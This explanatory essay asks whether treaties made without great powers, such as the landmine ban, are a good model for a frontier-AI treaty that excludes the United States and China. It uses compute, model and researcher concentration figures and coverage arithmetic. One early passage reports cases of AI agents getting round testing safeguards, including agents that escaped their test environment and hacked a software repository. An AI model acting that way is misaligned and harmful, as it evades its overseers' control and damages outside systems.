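# Why the concentration of frontier AI in the United States and China weakens analogies with disarmament treaties

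## The argument and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, and the work of training them. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work. During 2026 several other governments began to press for international rules on it, and the United States has so far refused. Those governments now have to decide whether to draft a treaty without the two states that matter most to it.

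Supporters of going ahead with an AI treaty without the major powers can cite two precedents. Large groups of states banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, while the United States, Russia and China stayed outside both treaties. The usual objection is that many countries made and held landmines, whereas frontier AI is largely concentrated in the United States and China, so the success of the mine ban is poor evidence about AI. This objection is plausible, but whether it holds depends on the figures behind it and on a couple of steps in the reasoning that are often left unstated.

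### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories were leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The signatories pointed to recent cases of AI systems that got round testing safeguards and broke into real-world systems. In the best-known case, in July, agents built by the American company OpenAI escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository for AI software.

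The signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

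The call is not a treaty, so leaders who sign it take on no legal duty, and "explore" is very weak diplomatic language. Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that the document creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and requires no testing; governments would have to negotiate all of that. *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, in The Straits Times, observed that the signatories do not openly propose to slow AI development.

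Many of the signatories, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, South Africa and Türkiye, are middle powers, states with diplomatic and economic weight but far less than the United States or China. Neither of those two countries signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day after the launch and listed Britain, France, Japan and India as also absent. Those absences have different meanings. France opened its own Paris Call in November, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has asked for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorses the idea.

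The American absence is declared policy. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country would reject any globalist scheme to control AI, and his science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN that the speed of progress was no reason to restrict AI through new structures of global governance. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports both statements. China's position is less clear. Beijing has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and favours governance through the UN, so its missing signature on a Nordic text is weak evidence of what it might join later. The assumption of "a treaty without the two states" is therefore fairly safe for the United States but more doubtful for China.

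Støre and Stubb addressed all UN members and did not propose to leave anyone out. If the United States keeps to its position, the remaining option is a treaty among willing states, and the older treaties serve as models for that fallback.

### The appeal to precedent, and the rule on outsiders

The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), launched at the UN a year before the Nordic call, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer may cross, and drew on past international agreements in support. For a treaty without the United States and China, the relevant precedents are agreements in which large powers stayed out or accepted no limits. Most of the comparisons come from four fields.

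- **Landmines.** The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.
- **Cluster munitions.** The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 imposes a similar ban on weapons that scatter many small explosives over an area, and the same three powers remain outside.
- **Nuclear weapons.** The United States and the Soviet Union largely drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 between them, while the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 has no nuclear-armed state among its parties.
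- **Climate.** The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it and China, though a party, had no limit to meet.

In 1997, governments banned landmines without waiting for the United States, Russia and China. There would be no ban if they had waited, and the ban did some good. The argument from these cases is that governments worried about AI should go ahead as well. This follows only if AI resembles landmines in whatever made the ban do good, and the objection is a claim about what that was.

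The argument also relies on a legal rule about which states a treaty binds. A party is a state that a treaty legally binds, and a non-party is any other state. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out the rules for treaties, provides that a treaty "does not create either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent". Article 35 adds that a non-party takes on an obligation only if it accepts it expressly and in writing. The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but this makes no difference here because lawyers regard the rule on non-parties as customary law older than the convention.

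Custom is also the only way around the rule. Under Article 38, a treaty provision can bind non-parties if it becomes customary law, which happens when states in general follow it and regard it as legally required. A custom on training frontier models seems very unlikely to form while the two states that train most of them do not follow it. On the usual view, a state that persistently objects while a custom is forming is not bound by it. The International Court of Justice also held in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969) that the practice needed to form a custom must include that of states whose interests are specially affected.

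### The objection, premise by premise

Commentators raised the objection within weeks of the call. Reporter.gr reported that many analysts expect little from a global standard-setter without the backing of the American and Chinese governments, and that the countries pushing hardest for safeguards are mostly consumers of AI and do not host the leading companies. A defence and technology adviser argued in The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* that a regime cannot succeed without China, the only country besides America with real frontier capability.

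His evidence came from cyber security. A UN group of governmental experts first met in 2004 and in 2015 produced eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave online; its successor deadlocked in 2016–17. He concluded that states can reach consensus norms only when the principal adversaries take part. The evidence is weaker than he suggested, because the adversaries took part from the start and the process still needed eleven years to produce voluntary norms. No smaller group tried to agree on binding rules during those years, so the cyber case doesn't show what one could have achieved.

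Put as an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The earlier treaties achieved something without the leading powers because much of the regulated activity lay with states that were willing to join.
2. Frontier AI lies mostly in the United States and China.
3. A treaty constrains mainly what its parties do.
4. So a treaty without the United States and China would constrain little of frontier AI.

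The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1, the historical premise, is included to deal with counterexamples. Someone who accepts that AI is concentrated can still object that the mine ban also lacked the great powers and still worked. According to premise 1, it worked because it covered most of the relevant activity even without them.

Two findings would overturn that reply. The first is that most of the world's mines, or most of the factories, were in states that stayed outside the treaty, and the treaty still reduced the harm. Premise 1 would then be false, because something other than the main holders' willingness to join would explain the success. The explanation would quite possibly be changes in what outsiders did, which would damage premise 3 as well. The second is that the older treaties achieved very little. Premise 1 would again be false, because there would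 be no success to explain, but supporters of an AI treaty would also lose their precedent. A middle possibility is that the treaties worked and covered a great deal, but that wide coverage was only part of the reason they worked, along with something else such as the weapon's modest military value.

Measurement could refute the claim that frontier AI lies mostly in the United States and China. The claim would be false if other states held a large share of the specialised chips, researchers or laboratories, or were gaining one fast enough to hold it by the time a treaty came into force. It could also be true of training but false of use. The Indian Express columnist himself noted that Chinese open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters, so that anyone can run and modify them) already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. A treaty on the use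 of frontier models would therefore have to cover activity in far more countries than a treaty on their training. The September call is mostly about testing before release, which falls somewhere between the two because a company releases a model into many national markets at once.

Evidence that a state changed its conduct because of a treaty it never joined would count against the third premise, that a treaty constrains mainly its parties. Writers on disarmament describe one way this can happen, which they call the stigma effect, where a treaty makes a practice disreputable and states outside the treaty give the practice up or hide it. Article 34 has no bearing on this because it governs legal obligation, and a state can change its behaviour without being legally obliged to.

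Even if premise 3 is true, the conclusion follows only if the parties to a treaty have too little influence over outsiders to matter. Parties regulate their own conduct, which includes what they buy, what they sell, and whom they admit to their markets. A treaty might oblige them to refuse untested models, or to withhold a component that foreign laboratories cannot get elsewhere. Each party would then be constraining only itself, consistent with the premise, but the treaty would still affect developers in the United States and China.

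People also treat the conclusion as broader than it is. The claim that a treaty "would constrain little of frontier AI" is about how much activity comes under rules. A treaty can have other purposes, such as providing a text for later members to join, so a critic who concludes that the treaty is not worth having needs a further premise.

### Measuring concentration and coverage

Words like "mostly" and "many" will not settle any of this. Four measures make the comparison between AI and the older cases possible.

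Concentration is how far a few states hold most of an activity. The simplest measure is the **top-two share**, the percentage that the two largest holders have between them. A drawback is that it cannot distinguish a pair of equals from one giant with a distant second. The **effective number of states** can. To find it, write each state's share as a fraction, square the fractions, add up the squares, and divide one by the total:

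N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Squaring the shares gives large holders heavy weight and tiny ones almost none. N is 10 if ten states hold equal shares and 1 if one state holds everything. Economists call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge how competitive a market is. Political scientists use its inverse, N, to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

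**Coverage** is the share of the regulated activity that takes place under the jurisdiction of a treaty's parties. It can be measured only after deciding which activity to count. For mines, this could be production, stockpiling or use, and coverage can differ greatly among the three. For AI, jurisdiction is also complicated, because an American company's data centre in Norway would fall under Norwegian law by location and be within reach of American law by ownership.

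In an invented example, one state holds 75% of some activity, a second holds 15%, and ten others hold 1% each. The squares of these shares are 0.5625, 0.0225 and ten times 0.0001, which add up to 0.586, so the effective number of states is about 1.7. The activity is more concentrated than if two states shared it equally, even though twelve take part. If fifty states share a second activity equally, at 2% each, the effective number is 50. The table gives the coverage of a treaty that every holder joins except the ones named.

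| Distribution | Top-two share | Effective number | Who stays out | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 15%, ten at 1% | 90% | 1.7 | The two largest | 10% |
| 75%, 15%, ten at 1% | 90% | 1.7 | The largest only | 25% |
| 75%, 15%, ten at 1% | 90% | 1.7 | The second only | 85% |
| 75%, 15%, ten at 1% | 90% | 1.7 | The ten small ones | 90% |
| Fifty at 2% | 4% | 50 | Any three | 94% |
| Fifty at 2% | 4% | 50 | Any thirty | 40% |

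The objection refers to the contrast between 10% and 94%. If the two largest holders stay out, coverage cannot exceed 100% minus their combined share, however many other states join. If a hundred more countries that do none of the activity signed, coverage would still be 10%.

The other rows show why concentration and non-participation need separate treatment. A treaty covers a concentrated activity fully if all its holders join, and covers 90% of it if only the two largest do. It covers just 40% of the scattered activity if thirty of the fifty holders refuse. Concentration by itself is therefore no obstacle to a treaty, and it may even help negotiators, because they have fewer governments to persuade. But it makes each large holder's decision matter more. In the concentrated example, coverage rises from 10% to 85% when the largest state joins, while in the scattered one each additional state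 adds two points. This lends some support to the Indian Express columnist's recommendation that middle powers build an architecture that both the United States and China can join later.

The effective number also matters here. If the two leaders had held 45% each, the top-two share would still be 90%, but the effective number would be about 2.5, and coverage would reach only 55% if just one of them joined. With one dominant holder, coverage depends almost entirely on whether that government joins.

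**Leakage** is the movement of a restricted activity from parties to non-parties, as when a company shifts a training run to a country with no rules. Climate economists express it as a percentage of what the parties cut. Suppose the treaty in the concentrated example covers 10% of the activity, its parties halve their activity, and 40% of the cut reappears abroad. The parties cut 5 percentage points of the world total, but 2 reappear elsewhere, so the world total falls by 3%. Coverage also drops from 10% to about 5%, because the parties now account for a smaller share of what remains. With the same assumptions and 94% coverage, the world total would fall by about 28%.

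Those sums leave out any change in the conduct of non-parties other than leakage. Write C for coverage, r for the fraction by which parties cut their activity, l for the rate of leakage, and e for the fraction by which non-parties cut theirs because of the treaty, whether out of stigma or to keep access to a market. The total reduction is then

C × r × (1 − l) + (1 − C) × e

The objection is that C is small for a treaty without the two states and that e is close to zero. But if C is 10%, even a modest e matters a good deal. If the non-parties in the concentrated example cut back by only 5%, that would remove 4.5% of the world total, more than the 3% that the parties removed by halving their own activity. In the scattered example, the same 5% cut would remove 0.3% of the world total.

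## How much of frontier AI lies in the United States and China

A treaty without the United States and China can cover at most the frontier AI in other countries. Governments publish no count of AI chips or laboratories by country, and most available figures come originally from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates trends in AI from public records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best-known annual survey of AI, also takes its data on models and chips from Epoch. Two reports that agree on a country's share may therefore be using the same estimate.

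### Where the chips stand

Companies train and run AI models on clusters, which are large groups of chips wired together. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI clusters and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, long strong in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares.

The estimate is based on a list of 500 AI supercomputers, dating from 2019 to 2025, that researchers from Epoch, Georgetown University and the Centre for the Governance of AI compiled from public sources for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The list covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and it consists mainly of systems that their owners chose to announce. American companies advertise their clusters to investors, but Chinese firms with restricted chips have good reason not to disclose theirs. Staff at the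 US Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data up to July 2025, therefore treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds.

Epoch has since tried a method that depends less on announcements. Almost all leading AI chips are made in Taiwan, so most cross a border on the way to their users and leave a customs record. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* combines these records with estimates of China's domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. China's supposed lower bound of 15% was therefore higher than the later estimate, probably because the list of clusters had missed a great deal of American capacity as well as Chinese capacity.

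Customs records can also place chips in Malaysia when they are actually in China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips.

The American share of new computing power rose from 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reproduced in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter. The newsletter also puts China's share at 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, since many of China's chips are weak.

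On these two estimates, between 10% and 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. A 2025 Oxford analysis, summarised in the Croatian magazine Bug's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, found 33 countries with data centres able to train or run AI models, and 24 with chips suited to training advanced ones. Counting all data centres makes AI compute look more evenly spread than it is, because most of them store files and host websites and, as Stanford HAI warns, a count ignores their size. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, which puts Germany ahead of China.

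### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A chip in Malaysia may belong to a Singaporean company and be used by a Chinese one. A treaty could place obligations on any of the three countries, so location is only one way to divide the world's compute among countries.

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips by allocating chipmakers' sales to buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It counts the chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Buyers worldwide had acquired roughly 20 million of these by the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculated separately that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies had just over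 5%, less than any one of the leading American owners.

Much of the remaining share, about 24%, is also American, since it includes xAI, whose two data centres in Memphis amounted to nearly 3% of the world total, and CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI. The American share by ownership is therefore between 71%, the five companies' share, and 95%, which assumes the whole remainder is American. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that American companies commonly build data centres abroad, and these figures count the chips there as American.

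China's 5% share understates what Chinese companies can use because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to 8 or 9%. That would still exclude rented chips, because the smuggling estimate covers only hardware physically moved into the country.

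In April 2026, two writers at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimated China's total AI computing power in different ways. One added up the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made and rented, and the other worked backwards from the computing power needed to train and serve China's models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which would be 14% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and somewhat less of the stock in April. The agreement is encouraging, but *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts its accuracy only within an order of magnitude. A later count by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives 4.6 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press report. The world's stock has probably more than doubled since the end of 2025, so even the higher count is only about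 a tenth of it.

The compute that Chinese companies rent abroad matters most for a treaty because it is in neither the United States nor China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that in November 2026 Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. They rented a third of their compute good enough to train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If the host countries joined a treaty, its rules would cover a good part of Chinese frontier training because of where the chips are, whatever Beijing decided.

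Chinese companies may not be able to keep training models in foreign data centres. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. It is uncertain whether the department will enforce the rule. If it does, Chinese companies will move their training home or do less of it, leaving the host countries with less training to regulate.

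Use of AI compute in the United States is more concentrated than ownership. Five American developers have more compute than any others in the world, yet together they probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which calls its estimates tentative. OpenAI's compute is fairly well known because the company disclosed its electrical capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15% of the world total. Anthropic and xAI bring the share to 20 to 30%, and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta add perhaps 15%. Much of the remaining compute is used to select advertisements and social media posts, run open-weight models, or serve smaller developers.

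National chip totals are thus only a rough measure of frontier AI. Hardly any of the 10 to 18% of compute outside the two states trains frontier models. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, added up the estimated training compute behind the models in Epoch's database to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. These are outside estimates, because the leading companies no longer disclose their training compute, but they would have to be wrong by a very large margin to change the result. A treaty that regulates the training of frontier models and assigns each model to its developer's home country would cover almost none of that training if the two states did not join.

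### Models and laboratories

Counting models gives a more even distribution. Epoch keeps a hand-picked database of notable models, which are those that advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or are frequently cited. Stanford HAI used this database to count 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong (listed separately from mainland China) had one each. The United States and China therefore produced 90% of the models attributed to these places.

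This list tends to overstate smaller countries' share of frontier AI, because it counts a model towards a country's total if at least one author works at an institution there, and because some notable models are far from the frontier in general ability. Even so, only one of the twenty organisations with the largest number of notable models in 2025 is from outside the United States and China, counting Hong Kong as part of China. That organisation, LG AI Research, released four of South Korea's five models.

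Mistral, a Paris company and the best-known developer outside the two states, is not on that list of twenty. Epoch AI's cluster data include a campus planned in France for Mistral's use, with about 500,000 of Nvidia's newer chips, or 1.3 million H100-equivalents, in 2028. If construction stays on schedule, Mistral's largest site will then have about three-quarters of the compute that OpenAI was already using at the end of 2025.

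Google DeepMind is harder to place. It has its headquarters in London, but Google bought it in 2014, and the AI Index counts its work under Google. The index credits Britain with only one notable model in total. If it counted all 12 of Google's notable models in 2025 as British, the top-two share would drop from 90% to 76%, and the effective number of states would rise from 2.3 to 3.1. That would overstate Britain's share, since Google also develops models in California, so it is the most that a different way of assigning Google's models could change the figures.

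The British government could in principle regulate what DeepMind's staff do in London. It would have less control over the rest of the operation, because DeepMind's American parent company owns the chips and could move work between offices. If Britain joined a treaty and the United States did not, DeepMind would be the most important frontier laboratory with a large presence in a member country. It would also be an obvious candidate for leakage, the movement of restricted work to countries outside the treaty.

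### Researchers

Talent is the resource in which other countries are strongest, and each country's share depends on which researchers count as "top". MacroPolo, a think tank in Chicago, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. It treated them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and the few whose papers were chosen for oral presentation as the top 2%. Of the top 20%, 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, compared with 59% and 11% three years earlier. Of the top 2%, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China.

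Much of the American lead comes from researchers educated in other countries. In the same data, 47% of the wider group took their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned with AI risk, now puts China's share of top researchers' first degrees at more than half, though it doesn't define "top". It adds that more of these graduates are staying to work in China.

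That lead depends on continued immigration. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, most steeply in the last year, although the country still has more of them than any other. China already accounts for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. However, citation counts cover only published work, and the companies with the most capable models publish less and less about them.

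About 30% of MacroPolo's top researchers worked outside the United States and China, so a treaty among other countries would cover a far larger share of the talent than of the compute. It is doubtful how much this would be worth, because a researcher in Zurich may work for an American company on chips in Iowa, and can move to California far more easily than a government can move a data centre. The figures also date from 2022, before the surge in investment that followed ChatGPT, and conference papers are weak evidence of who is good at managing a very large training run.

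### One dominant state, or two

The table compares the resources. Where the sources do not break down the countries other than the United States and China, the effective number is a range, and its lower end assumes that none of those countries holds more than 10% of the total.

| Resource | United States | China | Top-two share | Effective number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in known clusters, by location, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 90% | 1.7 |
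| Compute supplied from 2022 to mid-2026, by location | 72% | 10% | 82% | 1.8–1.9 |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71–95% | 5% | 76–100% | 1.1–2.0 |
| Notable models, 2025 | 56% | 34% | 90% | 2.3 |
| Top 20% of researchers, by workplace, 2022 | 42% | 28% | 70% | 3.5–3.9 |
| Top 2% of researchers, by workplace, 2022 | 57% | 12% | 69% | 2.7–2.9 |
| Top 20% of researchers, by first degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% | 65% | 3.5–3.9 |

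The first three rows all measure compute, and the effective number in each is no higher than it would be with two equal holders. Grouping the United States and China together therefore hides a large inequality between them. The American share is five times China's by cluster location, seven times by chips supplied, and about fourteen times or more by ownership. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in AI training compute at sixteenfold, according to ServerNews, and 80,000 Hours uses the same ratio for computing power in general.

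The gap between the two countries also appears in individual data centres and company revenue. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's survey. China's six leading AI companies earn roughly a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have much less to spend on the next generation of chips.

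Because of this inequality, a treaty would lose far more coverage without the United States than without China. Based on the figures for chips supplied, it would cover 90% of the compute if every country except China joined, but 28% if every country except the United States did. China is the more likely of the two to join at some point, but it would add less coverage.

Notable models and researchers are divided more evenly between the two countries than compute is. China produces a third of the world's notable models despite its small share of compute, so its absence from a treaty would matter much more than that share would imply. Premise 2 holds under every definition for the compute behind frontier training, but only in a weak form for talent, because close to a third of the best researchers work outside both countries.

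### Why old capabilities spread while the frontier does not

A supporter of the treaty can accept that frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China but argue that this will not last, because computers have a long record of becoming cheaper. If dozens of countries could build today's most capable models by the time the treaty came into force, AI would be more like landmines, which many countries can make.

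The reply is right about today's models. Chips become cheaper for the work they do, and researchers find ways to reach the same result with less calculation. If researchers' methods improve by a factor a each year, and the compute that a dollar buys grows by a factor p, then the cost of training a model to a fixed level after t years is

cost after t years = cost today / (a × p)ᵗ

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues provide a standard estimate of *a*. Their paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a yearly factor of 2.8, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. For *p*, Epoch AI gives an improvement of about 30% a year, a factor of 1.3.

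If a model costs $100 million to train today, training one of the same ability in three years would cost about $2 million at the central estimate, about $8 million at the slowest rate in the interval, and about $300,000 at the fastest. Even at the slowest rate, a medium-sized company or a national research programme could afford it.

Over the same period, training a frontier model becomes more expensive. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- or fivefold a year, though Epoch AI cautions that data on closed models are thin after early 2025. After allowing for cheaper compute, the cost rises three- to fourfold a year. If that continued, the successor to a frontier run that costs $100 million today would cost between $3 billion and $6 billion in three years. The leading companies also benefit from better methods, but they use the gains to train more capable models rather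 than to save money.

This calculation has several weaknesses. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which does not capture much of the recent progress from later stages of training. Some of the gains probably work best in very large models, so small developers would benefit less. The calculation also covers only the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments. The same caution applies to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that claimed in early 2025 to have trained a model rivalling the best American ones for $6 million, because its experience and earlier experiments presumably cost a good deal more.

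A country has to keep buying chips to keep up with the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A country with a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 had about 5% of the world's stock. If the world's stock grows at the same rate as sales, the country has to multiply its own stock by 2.5 every year to stay at 5%. If it buys nothing more, its share falls to 2% after one year and below 1% after two.

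### How long a capability stays in few hands

Most countries will never need to train their own equivalent of an old frontier model, because developers elsewhere will release one for free. Most Chinese developers release their best models with open weights, so users pay nothing for the training.

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. ServerNews reports the same interval from the Institute for Progress, and since both also give the sixteenfold ratio for compute, they probably draw on the same work. If a typical leading Chinese developer publishes its model promptly, only American companies have a given level of test performance for roughly half a year. After that, anyone with enough chips to run the Chinese model can match it.

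Test scores probably understate how far Chinese models trail American ones. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so a model that matches another on these may still do worse on long, unfamiliar tasks. The Institute for Progress credits much of China's rapid progress to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this aggressively and maliciously. If the institute is right, Chinese progress depends partly on access to American models, and the lag would grow if American companies managed to cut off that access.

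The lag could also grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models. It is hard to earn money by giving models away, and any developer that has openly released a model near the frontier can decide not to release its next one. Nobody can recall the models already published, however, so their capabilities will remain available.

Running a model takes much less compute than training its successor. A country with 1% of the world's compute at the end of 2025 would have had 200,000 H100-equivalents, which is ample for running open-weight models for a great many users but under an eighth of what OpenAI alone was using at the time. Access to a model's weights lets a country use the model and regulate its use at home, but does little to bring the next frontier training run under that country's jurisdiction.

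### The forecast to 2031

Chips could in principle spread to other countries too, and governments and companies have announced very large data centre projects outside the United States and China. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, lists projects totalling almost 24 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. The whole world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the beginning of 2026.

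The forecasters expect the world total to reach about 370 gigawatts by 2031, so these projects will be much smaller relative to the total when they open than they would be today. Under current policies, the forecasters expect the United States to have a little under 70% of the total in 2031, China about 15%, Europe slightly over 5% and everyone else about 11%. They expect Europe's share to rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall because other regions build faster. In 2031, the top-two share would be about 84% and the effective number of states about 2, both close to their current values.

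The forecasters also describe a scenario in which Europe makes a serious effort and triples its share of the world's compute to 15% by 2031. Most of that gain comes from the American share, which drops by about nine points, and the combined share of the United States and China falls to roughly 74%. Even then, a treaty without those two states would cover only about a quarter of the world's compute.

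These numbers measure electrical power, which overstates China's share of computing power because its chips use more electricity for the same work. China currently has about 11% of the total in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100-equivalents. Its predicted rise is also uncertain. The forecasters take it from other researchers' unpublished work, and Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that could fall to around 1% by 2028. If Epoch is right, the United States may have no close rival in 2031.

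The forecast classifies projects by location, but some of the largest projects outside the United States will have American users. The Emirati company G42 is building the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but it will operate the site with several American companies, and OpenAI is to use part of it. The Emirates could regulate that part if they joined a treaty, but they might not be willing to risk losing their American partners by doing so.

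How long the concentration lasts depends on what a treaty regulates. If it covers the most capable models at any given time, the regulated activity will, on present forecasts, stay in the United States and China until at least 2031, and mostly in the United States. If it covers every model above a fixed level of capability, the use of such models will spread within about a year of their first appearance, provided that Chinese developers keep publishing theirs. Training them will stay concentrated for longer, perhaps three years on the figures above, before many countries can afford it.

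Laws already set fixed thresholds for AI models, usually in terms of compute because it is easier to measure than capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²³ operations, a hundred times lower, would have covered only a handful of laboratories in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses this lower threshold to define large-scale models and puts the cost of crossing it at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, which many universities could now afford.

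A treaty with a fixed threshold that excluded the United States and China would therefore cover very little at first. Its coverage would grow each year as companies in member countries learned to build what American companies had built some years before, so its rules would reach each capability late. If the parties raised the threshold to keep pace with the newest models, the rules would reach dangerous capabilities sooner, but most of the activity above the threshold would again be in the two states that had stayed out.

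## Landmines and cluster munitions: many producers, large stockpiles outside the treaties

According to premise 1 of the objection, the mine ban worked because states willing to join carried out much of the activity it regulated. The treaty covers antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. In the late 1990s, making, selling, storing and laying these mines were each distributed differently among states, and premise 1 fits some of these activities much better than others.

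### Many factories, a few large arsenals

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities that campaigned for the treaty, publishes an annual survey of mines. The first edition, *Landmine Monitor 1999* (1999), identified 54 past and present producers, of which 38 had stopped. Eight of the twelve biggest producers and exporters of the previous thirty years had signed the treaty, including Italy, Belgium, France and Britain. The 16 remaining producers included the United States, Russia and China. Several of the 16 had made no mines for years and were listed only because they refused to rule out making more.

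These figures support premise 1. They also suggest that the treaty itself had some effect, because 17 of the former producers had no restriction on production before they signed. But a count of producers gives Norway and China equal weight.

Stored mines were much more concentrated. The campaign estimated that 108 countries held more than 250 million mines in 1999, about three-quarters of them in China, Russia and the United States. The table compares those estimates with those in the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), excluding small numbers kept for training.

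| Country | 1999 estimate | 2025 estimate | Party to the treaty in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 110 million | under 5 million | No |
| Russia | 60–70 million | 26.5 million | No |
| United States | 11 million | 3 million | No |
| Ukraine | 10 million | 3.4 million | Yes |
| Italy | 7 million | none | Yes |
| India | 4–5 million | 4–5 million | No |
| Sweden | 3 million | none | Yes |
| Pakistan | no figure | 6 million | No |
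| All countries | over 250 million | about 50 million | |

Landmine Monitor's *Global stockpiles of antipersonnel mines*, a slightly later summary, put the world total at 235 to 240 million. Taking the midpoint of each range, China and Russia together held 74% of the mines, and the effective number of states holding them was 3.4. Stockpiled mines were therefore about as concentrated as the best AI researchers are today, but less concentrated than AI compute.

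Coverage was correspondingly low. According to the campaign's fact sheet on stockpiles, signatories held 25 to 30 million mines at the end of the 1990s, and non-signatories held 225 to 250 million. Coverage was therefore about 10%, the same as in the invented example where the two largest holders stay out. Many signatories had not yet ratified the treaty, and the states already bound by it held only about 5% of the total.

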